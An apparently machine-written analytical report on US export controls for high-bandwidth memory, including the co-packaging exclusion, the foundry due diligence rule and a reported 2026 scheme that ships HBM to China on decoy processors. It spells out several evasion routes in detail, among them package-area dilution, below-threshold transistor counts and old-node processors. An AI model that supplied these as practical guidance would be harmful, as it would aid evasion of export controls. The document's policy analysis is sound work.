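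Items in 3A991, including chips classified under 3A991.p, are subject to anti-terrorism controls, which do not require a licence merely because the items are going to China or Hong Kong. The exporter still has to check the rules on who will use them and for what. Chip factories and packaging firms must also deal with a presumption that chips made with modern processes are powerful.

A package outside 3A090 may also fall outside the foreign direct product rule that brings Korean memory under US law, which covers items in 3A090 and other advanced computing products. If a Taiwanese company designs a package that is in neither group and has it packaged in Taiwan, that rule does not bring it under the Export Administration Regulations, though others may, such as the separate rules for companies on the Entity List. BIS also requires the commercial invoice for a shipment of HBM to show 3A090.c,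 and the invoice for powerful chips to show their number. This requirement does not apply to a package outside 3A090, so a customs officer reading its invoice may see only a processor.

The weak package needs no licence, and BIS has become more willing to approve some of the chips that do. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) reports that since 15 January 2026 the agency has reviewed applications for certain high-performance chips case by case, under strict conditions, instead of presuming refusal.

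The designer can describe this package honestly and still avoid the licence. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules for chip factories in January 2025, it was worried that designers would pass off powerful chips as weak ones, and it looked for facts that a factory could verify without trusting its customer. But a processor with a total processing performance (TPP) of 800 is weak, and its data sheet can be entirely accurate, as a laboratory test would confirm. Any deception would concern what the designer expects to happen to the memory, which cannot be discovered by testing the processor.

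Even if nobody removes the memory, the package could be more useful than its TPP suggests. With the 8 terabytes per second of Blackwell Ultra's memory, the weak processor could perform

100 trillion operations per second ÷ 8 trillion bytes per second = 12.5 operations per byte.

Generating text for one user takes only about two operations for each byte read from memory when every weight is an 8-bit number. On paper, the weak processor can therefore compute fast enough to keep up with its memory for about six users at once. For a single user, it could generate text roughly as fast as Blackwell Ultra if both ran a model of the same size in the same 8-bit format. It would be far slower at reading long prompts or serving many users at once, and a decoy might not have circuits that can use its memory at full speed. But a designer who wanted a working product could build a chip that does. This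 casts some doubt on BIS's view that the controls on the finished product are sufficient, even if nobody removes the memory from the package.

### Dividing by the area of the package

The note to 3A090.c contains another possible way for packaged HBM to avoid the controls, which does not depend on the processor. To calculate the memory bandwidth density of a stack inside a package, exporters must "use the memory bandwidth of the packaged device and the area of the package".

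At 1,229 gigabytes per second, a packaged stack of HBM3E therefore falls to the limit of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre when the package covers

1,229 ÷ 2 = 614.5 square millimetres,

a square with sides of about 25 millimetres. In a package measuring exactly 25 by 25 millimetres, the stack would have a density of 1,229 ÷ 625, or 1.97, and would no longer meet the description in 3A090.c.

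The package area needed rises with the bandwidth. At the speeds given in the Wikipedia article *High Bandwidth Memory*, a stack of HBM2E would need a package of about 230 square millimetres, and a stack of HBM4 would need about 1,024, a square 32 millimetres on each side. Each additional stack adds its bandwidth, so two stacks of HBM3E would need 1,229 square millimetres and eight would need 4,916, a square of about 70 millimetres on each side. These packages are large, but manufacturers already make server processors in packages of roughly that size.

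The calculation makes no difference for a genuine AI chip, because the co-packaging exclusion has already removed the chip from 3A090.c. It would matter for packages that the exclusion does not cover. If BIS decided that processing was not the dominant function of a decoy package, the exporter could reply that the package was too large to count as HBM. On the same reading, the exporter might not need a processor at all, because a stack of HBM3E alone in an oversized package would escape the control that BIS wrote for such memory.

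That result is a good reason to distrust the reading. BIS chose the density test to make the control hard to design around, so it is unlikely to have intended a larger package to remove the control. Under the note's last sentence, 3A090.c also includes HBM permanently attached to a control interface. That sentence does not mention package size, so BIS could argue that such a product stays under control however large its package is. An exporter could answer that the sentence only describes a kind of HBM, which must still have a density above 2 like any other.

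BIS's explanation of the December 2024 rule repeats that exporters should classify a packaged stack by the area of the package, but it gives no reason or worked example, so it does not settle whether a large package takes HBM3E out of 3A090.c. No lawyer or official appears to have published the view that it does, and TechRadar attributes the gap to the co-packaging exclusion alone. The smugglers that The Information described do not seem to have relied on the size of the package either, since they paid to have processors made.

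## The checks that chip factories and packaging firms must make

Before the designer in Taiwan has anything to send to Hong Kong, a factory must make the processor and a packaging firm must attach the memory. Since January 2025, the foundry due diligence rule has required both to treat almost any modern logic chip as a powerful AI chip until they have specific evidence that it is not. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The rule is strict about how powerful a processor is, but a deliberately weak one passes easily.

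### Why BIS stopped relying on the designer's word

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* links the rule to chips made by TSMC that ended up with Huawei. The case showed how Chinese firms could get around the controls through shell companies and intermediary design firms. A factory may know little about the chips it makes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) noted that contracts can forbid a factory from analysing confidential design information, that performance is hard to judge from a design file, and that another company may do the final packaging.

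BIS had already told factories in October 2023 to treat it as a warning sign if a product would contain HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. The factory then had to investigate before going ahead. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits for powerful processors. A customer could also order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and pay a packaging firm to build it into a more powerful product.

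BIS therefore based the new rule on two facts that companies can check without trusting the customer. The factory knows which manufacturing process it used, and the factory and the packaging firm can together work out the number of transistors.

### What the companies must presume

The rule applies to logic chips made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, and to logic chips with non-planar transistors at any node. A node is a generation of manufacturing process, and a lower number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area. When a factory or packaging firm exports such a chip, or hands it over within a country, it must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and that its designer made or marketed it for data centres. If the company cannot overcome this presumption, it must meet every licence requirement for 3A090.a, even if the chip is slow.

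The presumption applies only to chip factories and packaging firms. If the packaging firm in Taiwan sends the finished packages straight to Hong Kong, it must first overcome the presumption, but if the designer collects them in Taiwan and exports them itself, it may classify them by their actual performance.

The presumption used to matter more for deliveries within Taiwan, at least on paper. In January 2025 BIS also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send 3A090.a chips anywhere in the world. A Taiwanese factory would have needed a licence, or a licence exception, to hand a presumed AI chip to a Taiwanese packaging firm. But BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and companies began to ask which older requirements still applied. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that BIS confirmed, in reply to one of these questions, that powerful processors still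 needed a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

BIS formally withdrew the worldwide requirement in November 2026 but kept the presumption. The presumption now seems to block a shipment only if a powerful AI chip would need a licence for that destination or customer. It therefore does not appear to block a delivery between two Taiwanese companies when neither has a Chinese parent.

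### Three ways to overcome the presumption

If a designer that BIS trusts provides a data sheet showing total processing performance and performance density below the limits for 3A090.a, the factory and the packaging firm may rely on it. They do not have to count transistors, and the packaging firm does not need BIS's approval.

BIS trusts two groups of designers in this way. It has vetted the "approved" designers and lists them by name. The list published in January 2025 has 33 companies, most of them American, including NVIDIA, Apple and Tesla. MediaTek and Realtek are on it from Taiwan, but no South Korean company is. "Authorised" designers qualify without being vetted in advance if they meet three conditions:

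- Their headquarters are in Taiwan or a country in group A:1 or A:5, two groups made up largely of US allies and partners.
- They are not located in Macau or a D:5 country and have no ultimate parent there.
- They agree to give the factory certain information, which the factory passes on to BIS every quarter.

The quarterly report lists the designer, its products and the quantities sold. The factory also fills in a questionnaire about the designer. It must check, for instance, whether the designer lacks a website, is ordering more than a company of its size would need, or is paying above the market price. If it cannot explain a "yes", it must investigate further before going ahead. The questionnaire also covers whether any other party to the transaction is based in Macau or a D:5 country. This might expose a designer that sells only to Hong Kong, but only if the factory knows who the designer's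 customers are and counts them as parties to its own sale. Neither the report nor the questionnaire has an entry for memory.

Without such a data sheet, the factory can overcome the presumption if it packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the finished package contains fewer than a set number of transistors. BIS accepts this attestation because a factory that does its own packaging knows what is in the package.

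A separate company that packages the chip can make the same attestation only if BIS has approved it. BIS published the rule with a list of 24 approved packaging firms, including TSMC, ASE and Amkor. Six of the 24 are South Korean: Samsung Electronics, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). BIS chose firms that were already working on chips of this kind and vetted each one.

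### The transistor limits

The general limit is 30 billion transistors. BIS allowed for higher limits later, but only for packages without HBM:

| Year of shipment | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion |
| 2027 | Below 30 billion | Below 35 billion |
| 2028 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion, read literally |
| 2029 onwards | Below 30 billion | Below 40 billion |

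HBM therefore makes no difference to the limit until January 2027. The limit drops in 2028 because BIS set one higher limit for shipments "completed in 2027" and another for those completed "in 2029 or thereafter", but none for the year between, almost certainly by mistake. In another slip, BIS tells companies in the last paragraph of the January 2025 note to presume that a chip is controlled if its package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. In its explanation of the rule, BIS gives the condition as "exceeding" the limit, which is the only version that makes sense.

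A factory or packaging firm can count in two ways. The simpler is to multiply the area of each die by the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre. Take a die of 400 square millimetres, made with a process that fits 100 million transistors into each:

400 × 100 million = 40 billion.

This figure is the most transistors the die could hold. If it is below 30 billion, the company can stop there. If not, the real number may still be much lower, because designers rarely fill the whole area so densely. The company may then use design software to estimate the number from the layout file. If the software gives 26 billion, for example, the chip is below the limit.

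The limit applies to the whole package, so a designer cannot avoid it by dividing a large processor into smaller dies. Four dies of 10 billion transistors each count as 40 billion when packaged together.

### Why the memory does not count

The total includes only logic dies made at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors. The memory chips in an HBM stack are not logic, so the total excludes them.

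This omission decides the outcome for a decoy, because memory consists of an enormous number of transistors. DRAM uses one for every bit it stores. Each stack on NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra holds 36 gigabytes:

36 billion bytes × 8 bits = 288 billion transistors.

If BIS counted these, a single stack would hold more than nine times the limit, and no package with modern HBM could pass. BIS was right to leave the memory out, because it wanted an estimate of computing power that was difficult to fake, and memory cells do not calculate.

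The stack's base die may be an exception, because it counts if it is a logic chip made with a modern enough process. By the simple method, a base die of 121 square millimetres, at 100 million transistors per square millimetre, would add about 12 billion transistors. Two such stacks and a processor with 10 billion transistors would total about 34 billion, which is over the limit. The packaging firm would then have to use the more exact estimate or rely on a data sheet from the designer. If the base die is made with an older process, adding stacks does not raise the count.

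### How a weak processor passes

The weak processor in the earlier example has a total processing performance of 800 and 100 square millimetres of modern logic. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, it has at most

100 × 100 million = 10 billion transistors,

a third of the limit. Unless the base dies count, an approved packaging firm could attach eight stacks of HBM3E and truthfully attest that the package is below 30 billion. A process three times as dense would bring the same processor up to the limit, but a designer who wants only the memory has no reason to pay for that.

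An authorised designer can pass the check even more easily, because it needs only a data sheet that truthfully gives the performance as 800. The factory would still report the product to BIS, so the agency might learn the decoy's name and how many the factory had sold. But the report would not show that each one was going into a package with HBM, which the factory may not know if another company does the packaging.

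The packaging firm knows whether a chip has HBM, since it attaches the stacks. From 2027 it will also have to take the HBM into account when it chooses the transistor limit. But the rule treats HBM only as a sign that the processor may be more powerful than the designer says. Once the packaging firm has shown that the processor is weak, the presumption no longer applies, and this rule does not require the firm to find out why anyone would attach such expensive memory to it.

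Overcoming the presumption shows only that the package is not a powerful processor under 3A090.a. The exclusion from 3A090.c also requires that processing be the package's dominant function, so a packaging firm's attestation does not complete the classification.

The designer can also avoid the presumption by using an older process. A processor made at 28 nanometres with planar transistors, the older, flat kind, is outside the rule. The factory needs no data sheet and files no quarterly report, and any packaging firm can attach the memory without BIS's approval. This would be a poor choice for a real AI chip, because older transistors take up more space and use more power. Those drawbacks matter very little to the maker of a decoy, since the workshop will throw the processor away.

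### What changed in November 2026

BIS revised the presumption in an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately while the agency invites comments. The rule has been in force since 19 November 2026 and mostly deals with Chinese companies that rent computing power in foreign data centres. The press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) describes the rule only as a measure against such remote access, and states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it.

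The part about factories concerns designers that are neither approved nor authorised. Small design firms had mostly relied on transistor counts, according to 이. Factories and packaging firms can no longer use these counts to overcome the presumption if the designer or its ultimate parent is in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. For these designers, only the data sheet of an approved or authorised designer can now overcome it.

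이 says the aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in South-East Asia and having factories in South Korea or Taiwan make them AI chips with transistor counts kept below the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, similarly gives the purpose as "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced chip production in third countries.

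Together with the conditions for approved and authorised status set in January 2025, the change leaves designers in the following position:

| Location of the designer and its ultimate parent | Designer's data sheet | Transistor count by the factory or an approved packaging firm |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea or Taiwan | Accepted if the designer is authorised or approved | Accepted |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil | Accepted only if BIS has approved the designer | No longer accepted |
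| China or another D:5 country | Not accepted | No longer accepted |

Under the last row, a company headquartered in China cannot become approved or authorised, so the factory has no way to overcome the presumption for it, even if the chip is for a television. A Chinese firm that wanted a decoy made with a modern process would therefore need a designer elsewhere to order it.

A designer in South Korea or Taiwan with no parent company in the restricted countries keeps all three options. It can use its own data sheet as an authorised designer, have a factory such as TSMC make and package the chip, or go to one of the 24 approved packaging firms. So whether the new rule would have hindered the design firm in the reported scheme depends on where that firm and its parent are based.

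Authorised status will soon become harder to keep. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) originally planned to require an application for approved status from 13 April 2026, but its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December 2026. After that, a designer will count as authorised only if it has applied for approved status, and only for 180 days from its application. A designer that applies on 31 December 2026 will lose authorised status at the end of June 2027 unless BIS approves it first.

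This will bring more designers under BIS's scrutiny. The agency can consider an applicant's ownership, compliance record and ability to prevent diversion, and may inspect its premises. Applicants must also list the modern logic chips they expect to design, with their technical specifications and intended uses. An official might well ask about a very slow processor listed for use with HBM. But a designer can still avoid applying by having an approved packaging firm count its chip's transistors, and a decoy has far fewer than the limit.

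### What the new rule means for HBM

The November rule appears to have left the controls on HBM unchanged. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary lists four changes: the restrictions on remote access, the licence requirement for five more countries, the narrower ways to overcome the presumption, and the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule. It mentions no change to 3A090.c or to the note that excludes co-packaged chips. The revised presumption applies to logic chips, so it does not affect a memory company that sells bare stacks.

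The new licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil is in section 742.6(a)(6)(iii), the paragraph on powerful processors and products that contain them. BIS's summary refers to "advanced semiconductors" in general, which could suggest that the requirement also covers HBM on its own. The requirement for HBM is in a separate paragraph, 742.6(a)(6)(i), and covers only Macau and the D:5 countries. A Korean manufacturer therefore still seems able to send HBM3E to a packaging firm in Malaysia without a licence, as long as it has no reason to know that the stacks are for a Chinese company. If the firm attaches them to weak processors, the new requirement does not apply to the finished packages either, unless the presumption applies to them.

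BIS now requires a licence for finished AI chips in the five countries it added, but not for bare HBM. It added these countries because of the risk that powerful chips would be diverted from there to China, and a licence requirement for memory would also have affected ordinary packaging work. But bare HBM could be diverted too, and it is the part that Chinese chipmakers find hardest to replace.

The new control on data centres covers everything in 3A090 except 3A090.c, the entry for HBM, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or with an ultimate parent there, access to a total processing performance of more than 12 million. Two hundred Blackwell Ultra chips, at 60,000 each, reach that figure.

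## The route reported in November 2026

On 2 November 2026 The Information described a scheme much like the earlier example of the Taiwanese designer. Its reporters spoke to smugglers, Huawei customers and other people who know the company's supply chain, according to Stan. The account centres on one smuggler, whom TechRadar, drawing on the technology site Wccftech, describes as a man in his forties who speaks fluent Chinese and Korean and has a background in the Korean chip industry. He runs what is nominally an ordinary chip design firm.

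### From the order to the workshop

The smuggler's firm designs cheap server processors that are too weak for any data centre to buy, but they give it a reason to order HBM in volume. A trading company that asked Samsung for thousands of stacks, with no chip to attach them to, would struggle to explain the order, whereas chip designers routinely buy HBM. The order also avoids the licence requirement for separate HBM, which does not cover a delivery outside China to a firm without a Chinese parent.

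Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and South-East Asia then attach Samsung and SK hynix memory to the processors. This step relies on the foundry due diligence rule, which a deliberately weak processor easily passes. Using firms in several countries makes the route harder to close, because the smuggler could move the work elsewhere if one government put pressure on its packaging firms.

The finished packages go to Hong Kong under the processor's export code. The smuggler relies on the co-packaging exclusion, which applies only if processing is the package's dominant function. The Chinese technology commentator AB Kuai.Dong, who popularized the story on X, called the arrangement a "compliant export", according to TechRadar.

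Couriers and daily commuters carry the packages from Hong Kong into mainland China in luggage and car boots. US rules count Hong Kong as part of China, so if a package's control number does not require a licence for Hong Kong, it does not require one for Shenzhen either. The secrecy is therefore odd, because if the packages were as ordinary as declared, the smuggler could send them by air freight. The carriers may be avoiding Chinese customs, or the smuggler may not want a record linking the packages to the workshops that take them apart.

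In the workshops, technicians heat the packages until the solder softens, lift off the memory and throw the processors away. Many stacks crack or warp in the process, and TechRadar, citing the *Seoul Economic Daily*, reports that failure rates are high. The note that excludes co-packaged chips does not require the buyer to keep the package whole. Once a stack is removed, it meets the description in 3A090.c again, so the rules require a US licence to sell it inside China. However, BIS is unlikely to discover what a workshop in Shenzhen sells.

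At current prices a smuggler can afford heavy losses. Suppose the memory, processor, packaging and transport together cost him $1,500 for every stack he ships. If a recovered stack sells for $4,000, he breaks even when three out of eight survive:

3 × $4,000 = 8 × $1,500 = $12,000.

If a stack sold for only $800, he would lose money even if every one survived.

### Why a stack costs $4,000

A chip broker in Shenzhen told The Information that one unit of HBM3E now cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. That is an increase of roughly four to thirteen times, depending on what "several hundred" means. An AI chip usually needs six to eight stacks, so *삼성·SK HBM, 중국서 4000달러에 거래"…미국 수출통제 뚫은 밀수 시장* (한, 2026) puts the memory for a single chip at $24,000 to $32,000, not counting the processor, server and electricity. At $500 a stack, the same memory would have cost $3,000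 to $4,000.

This figure comes from one broker, who has an interest in quoting high prices. But Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), published five days before The Information's report, gives it some support. Two people familiar with the plans of the Chinese memory maker CXMT told Reuters that Chinese chipmakers were increasingly looking for HBM through unofficial channels, where it could cost several times more.

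The US ban cannot explain the increase by itself, because it had been in force for most of a year when the price was still several hundred dollars. One likely reason is that Chinese companies have been using up the HBM they bought before the ban. SemiAnalysis put that stockpile at about 13 million stacks, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung, according to TechRadar. Another is that memory is scarce worldwide. *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期* (林, 2026) reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that global DRAM supply falls about 17 per cent short of demand in 2026 and will fall about 15 per cent short in 2027. Part of the $4,000 price therefore probably reflects a shortage that buyers outside China also face.

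Most of the smuggled memory reportedly goes to Huawei's customers. The company that sells an AI chip normally obtains the memory for it too. Huawei cannot buy HBM directly from the Korean makers, so it has told some customers who ordered AI chips to find the memory themselves, according to *韓 HBM 없으면 中 AI칩 못 만든다”…밀수업자들 기상천외한 수법까지* (서, 2026). An internet company that wants 1,000 chips would then have to find 6,000 to 8,000 stacks, costing $24 million to $32 million. Such a company is unlikely to have dealt with memory makers before, and Samsung and SK hynix cannot sell to it without a licence, which BIS would probably refuse, so it is left with a broker or a Chinese manufacturer.

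The chip at issue is the Ascend 960DT. Huawei has told customers that it will perform twice as well as the existing product and be among the most powerful processors China can make for itself. Huawei has also reportedly promised that the chip will use mostly Korean memory, which is remarkable for an unreleased chip because Samsung and SK hynix both say they follow the export rules. Huawei may still have memory stacks from before the ban, or it may expect its customers to keep finding them.

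Other Chinese designers have the same problem. Reuters reported in September that Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had raised the prices of their current and next AI chips by 20 to 50 per cent, as the cost of memory made it harder to increase production. AI companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot need these chips to train models and run them for users.

### What CXMT can supply

Demand for smuggled HBM would fall if Chinese companies could make enough of their own. CXMT is the closest to doing so. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* was the first to report that the company had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. In late October Reuters reported that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese AI chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. Both reports could be true if the first quantities were mainly samples.

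CXMT's difficulty is its yield, the share of its output that works well enough to sell. Stacking makes a good yield hard to reach, because one bad layer can spoil the whole stack. Suppose a stack has twelve memory chips, and each chip, together with its connections, works 90 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, the share of good stacks is

0.9¹² ≈ 0.28, or 28 per cent.

For 70 per cent of stacks to work, each layer has to work about 97 per cent of the time. A manufacturer with a good yield on each layer can therefore still throw away most of its stacks.

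Estimates of CXMT's yield differ:

| Source of the estimate | Date | Yield of HBM3E |
|---|---|---|
| Two people familiar with CXMT's plans, quoted by Reuters | 28 October 2026 | 20 to 30 per cent |
| Nomura, an investment bank | 3 December 2026 | About 25 per cent after final testing |
| Morgan Stanley | 5 December 2026 | About 40 per cent |

For comparison, Reuters' sources put SK hynix's yield at around 70 per cent. Their figure for CXMT is the best sourced, since it comes from people with knowledge of the company's plans, and Nomura's later estimate agrees with it. Morgan Stanley's estimate is the newest. 장 (2026) reports in *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%* that the bank bases it on its own inquiries and also says CXMT started mass production in November. The two banks' estimates may differ partly because Nomura counts the stacks that pass the final test, and a count taken earlier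 in production would be higher.

At a yield of 25 per cent, CXMT has to build four stacks to get one it can sell. At 40 per cent it needs only two and a half, so the same production line would deliver 60 per cent more memory. According to 林, CXMT is aiming for 50 to 70 per cent by the second quarter of 2027. That target is ambitious but not absurd. 장 cites Chinese press reports that Samsung and SK hynix had yields of only 10 to 20 per cent when they began mass production of HBM3E in 2024, though neither company publishes such figures.

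Even with a good yield, CXMT's memory would not match the Korean product. One of Reuters' sources said that in tests it performed more like SK hynix's HBM3, the previous generation, than the company's HBM3E. HBM3 normally delivers 819 gigabytes per second, a third less than the 1,229 of fast HBM3E, and a chip generating text for a single user would slow down by about the same proportion. CXMT's version is also likely to cost more than foreign HBM3E at its ordinary price, but that matters little while the alternative costs $4,000. CXMT plans to stack and package its HBM at a 17.1 billion yuan factory in Shanghai, whose completion has also slipped from the middle of 2026 to the end of the year.

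Morgan Stanley expects China's own HBM3E to supply about 800,000 AI chips in 2027. According to 林, the bank calculates that more than 80 per cent of China's AI chip shipments that year would still have to do without it. If 800,000 is less than a fifth of the total, the total is above 4 million, and more than 3.2 million chips need memory from somewhere else. At six stacks each, that is

3.2 million × 6 = 19.2 million stacks,

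considerably more than the whole stockpile that SemiAnalysis estimated. The real need is probably smaller, because some chips use fewer stacks or a different kind of memory. Even so, CXMT is unlikely to put the smugglers out of business in 2027.

### How good the evidence is

Nearly everything known about the decoy route comes from a single article. Stan, 서, 한, TechRadar and Tom's Hardware all retell it, so their agreement does not confirm it. Stan, writing in The Next Web, states that the publication has not independently verified the story. TechRadar objected that the article relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes, seizures, company names or failure rates.

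The missing names are the most serious of these gaps. If the design firm were named, anyone could look up its owners, its products and perhaps its exports. Outsiders cannot now tell whether it has a Chinese parent, which would change the legal position of its first order. The lack of seizures is less informative, because customs officers have no obvious reason to stop a package whose papers correctly describe a slow processor, and the route could operate for a long time without a seizure.

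Still, there are good reasons to believe the core of the story. The Information spoke to people at different points in the trade, including buyers and sellers. The scheme closely fits the wording of the US rules and resembles a case in Taiwan that SemiAnalysis reported in 2025. Reuters' sources independently described Chinese chipmakers buying HBM through unofficial channels at inflated prices. They did not say how that memory entered China, so their account supports the existence of a black market but not the use of decoy processors.

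Huawei could have taken the Samsung and SK hynix memory found in its Ascend 910C from the stockpile, so that memory is limited evidence of the reported route. Stacks made after December 2024 would be stronger evidence, because they could not have left the factory before the ban. Even those might have reached China another way, such as through a front company that lied about its customer.

People in the industry also disagree about whether the last step works. The president of Faraday, the Taiwanese firm in the 2025 case, said that nobody could recover an HBM unit by desoldering it. The Information's sources say that workshops do this, though many attempts fail. A price of $4,000 makes the sources' account more plausible, because a process that ruins half the stacks can still be profitable. Without a failure rate, however, it is impossible to say how much usable memory the workshops recover.

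The extent of the trade is the least certain part. The Information wrote that the technique "has begun to catch on among smugglers" but that its full extent is unclear. One smuggler who orders memory from South Korea, possibly the man with the design firm, said that several other dealers now use his route. He thinks their growing number makes them easier for regulators to notice, and he expects both South Korea and the United States to enforce their rules more strictly. According to 서, he plans to sell most of his stake in his company next year.

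A rough calculation shows how such a trade could make its participants rich and still matter little to China as a whole. Say a courier carries 100 packages a day with two stacks in each. In a year that comes to

100 × 2 × 365 = 73,000 stacks,

worth $292 million at $4,000 each if all of them survive. They would be enough for about 9,100 AI chips with eight stacks each, or 0.3 per cent of the 3.2 million chips that Morgan Stanley's figures leave without Chinese HBM3E. Supplying a tenth of those chips would take about 35 such couriers every day, again without any losses.

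Carrying that many packages across the border would be feasible, since large numbers of people cross between Hong Kong and Shenzhen daily, but obtaining the memory would be harder. Supplying thirty-five couriers would take about 2.6 million stacks a year. Samsung and SK hynix cannot meet demand from their established customers, and they would surely notice orders of that size from unknown design firms. The route as described therefore looks better suited to tens of thousands of stacks a year than to millions, unless many firms take part or someone inside the supply chain helps.

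### Replies from the companies and governments

Samsung and SK hynix told The Information that they follow export rules, and SK hynix specified both South Korean and US rules. SK hynix also said it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. These statements could be true even if the companies' memory ends up in Huawei's Ascend chips, because on the route the smugglers described, the memory makers sell to a chip design firm, and Huawei's customers buy the stacks from a broker several steps later.

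한 cites a warning by The Information that the US government could start to scrutinise the two companies if their memory turns up in Chinese AI chips, even if they never sold it to China. In a similar case, the US government investigated TSMC after its chips appeared in a Huawei product in 2024, then ordered it to stop exporting AI chips to China. Such an order could do less damage to the Korean companies' HBM sales in China, since the ban already rules those out. New checks on their sales to design and packaging firms elsewhere, which handle most of the world's HBM, would be a greater risk.

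The broker who quoted the $4,000 price rejects the word "smuggler" and described the work as a contribution to the homeland. If other dealers feel the same way, a US warning is unlikely to deter them, and enforcement would have to focus on the companies outside China that supply and package the memory.

No government appears to have responded publicly to the report by early December 2026. English and Korean news coverage includes no announcement of an investigation in Washington, Seoul, Taipei, Hong Kong or Beijing, although the international press could have missed a local announcement in the last three. Investigators often work for months before saying anything publicly, so an investigation may already be under way. The BIS rule of 19 November came 17 days after the report, but it was aimed at remote access to powerful processors, not at co-packaged memory.

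## The Taiwanese case of 2024–2025 and earlier warnings

The co-packaging exclusion was public from the day BIS published the HBM ban in December 2024, and early commentary came close to identifying its weakness. CSIS pointed out that companies buying AI chips are "by default" also buying HBM, which implies that a company could buy a chip only for its HBM. A discussion of the same rules in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, included a more general warning that the US government needed a full year between updates, because it had to agree more than 200 pages of rules with industry and allied governments, while China "rapidly identifies every loophole". Finding this loophole seems to have taken weeks. By late January 2025, about a month after exporters had to start complying, the research firm SemiAnalysis believed it had found a working scheme.

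### CoAsia, Faraday and SPIL

SemiAnalysis first raised the matter privately, then publicly named the companies on 16 April 2025 in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025). According to the article, CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, supplied HBM2E to Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese company that designs chips to order. Faraday had the Taiwanese packaging firm SPIL attach the memory to a cheap 16-nanometre logic die, then shipped the packages to China, where the buyers could desolder the memory.

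HBM2E is two generations older than HBM3E, but Huawei still needed it. The Korean memory in its Ascend 910C was also HBM2E, according to press reports reposted on the industry forum SemiWiki.

A later article, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), wrongly states that the US ban covers only memory more advanced than HBM2E. The bandwidth density of HBM2E is about twice the limit in 3A090.c, so CoAsia would have needed a licence to send the same stacks on their own to a Chinese company.

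The speed of the scheme suggests some preparation. A new 16-nanometre chip normally takes months to manufacture even after its design is finished, but SemiAnalysis gave its private warning less than two months after BIS published the ban. Faraday must therefore have had the die, or had it on order, before the ban. An early order is plausible, since the press had reported for months that restrictions on HBM were coming.

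The evidence for this was mainly CoAsia's revenue, which rose steeply in early 2025, just after the ban took effect. Patel and his co-authors wrote that this was "no coincidence". The timing is suggestive, but the revenue shows only that CoAsia was selling more, not what it sold or what the buyers in China did with it. The most damaging claim, that the companies used weak solder to make the memory easy to remove, is qualified with "We think" in the original account.

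Investors had a more innocent explanation for Faraday's own growth. In a research note listed on Smartkarma's page *Faraday Technology (3035 TT)*, written a week after the SemiAnalysis article, the analyst Vincent Fernando attributed Faraday's rising sales to packaging services for AI chips and expected strong growth to continue into the second quarter. The sales figures fit both explanations, because attaching HBM to a logic die is an advanced packaging service whether or not anyone intends to remove the memory later, and Faraday would have booked the income the same way.

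Faraday denied breaking export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei, according to TechRadar. Neither statement contradicts much of what SemiAnalysis had published. SemiAnalysis had itself called the shipments "technically allowed", and Faraday could have sold to a Chinese company that passed the memory on to Huawei without telling Faraday. Faraday designs chips for others, so it may also be that a customer planned the scheme and Faraday only filled the order. The weak solder would be harder to explain that way, since somebody would have had to ask SPIL for it.

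By September SemiAnalysis believed that the shipments had stopped because of its own publicity. The evidence was again revenue, which had returned to normal. That is consistent with an end to the scheme, but also with the end of an ordinary large order or a move to a distributor nobody was watching. Patel and colleagues acknowledged that HBM could still be reaching China from other sources. If publicity did stop the shipments, the public article probably mattered more than the private warning, because in April the firm was still describing the trade in the present tense.

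The September article also described the exported products as "non-functional chips", a more serious allegation than the one in April. A cheap processor still processes data, even if slowly, but processing can hardly be the dominant function of a chip that does not work. If the later description is accurate, it undermines the earlier statement that the exports were allowed.

### Can anyone recover the memory?

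Faraday's president, Steve Wang, also disputed the last step. "It is impossible to recover an HBM unit through desoldering," he told the *Taipei Times*, according to TechRadar. If that were true, the packages would have been useless for supplying memory.

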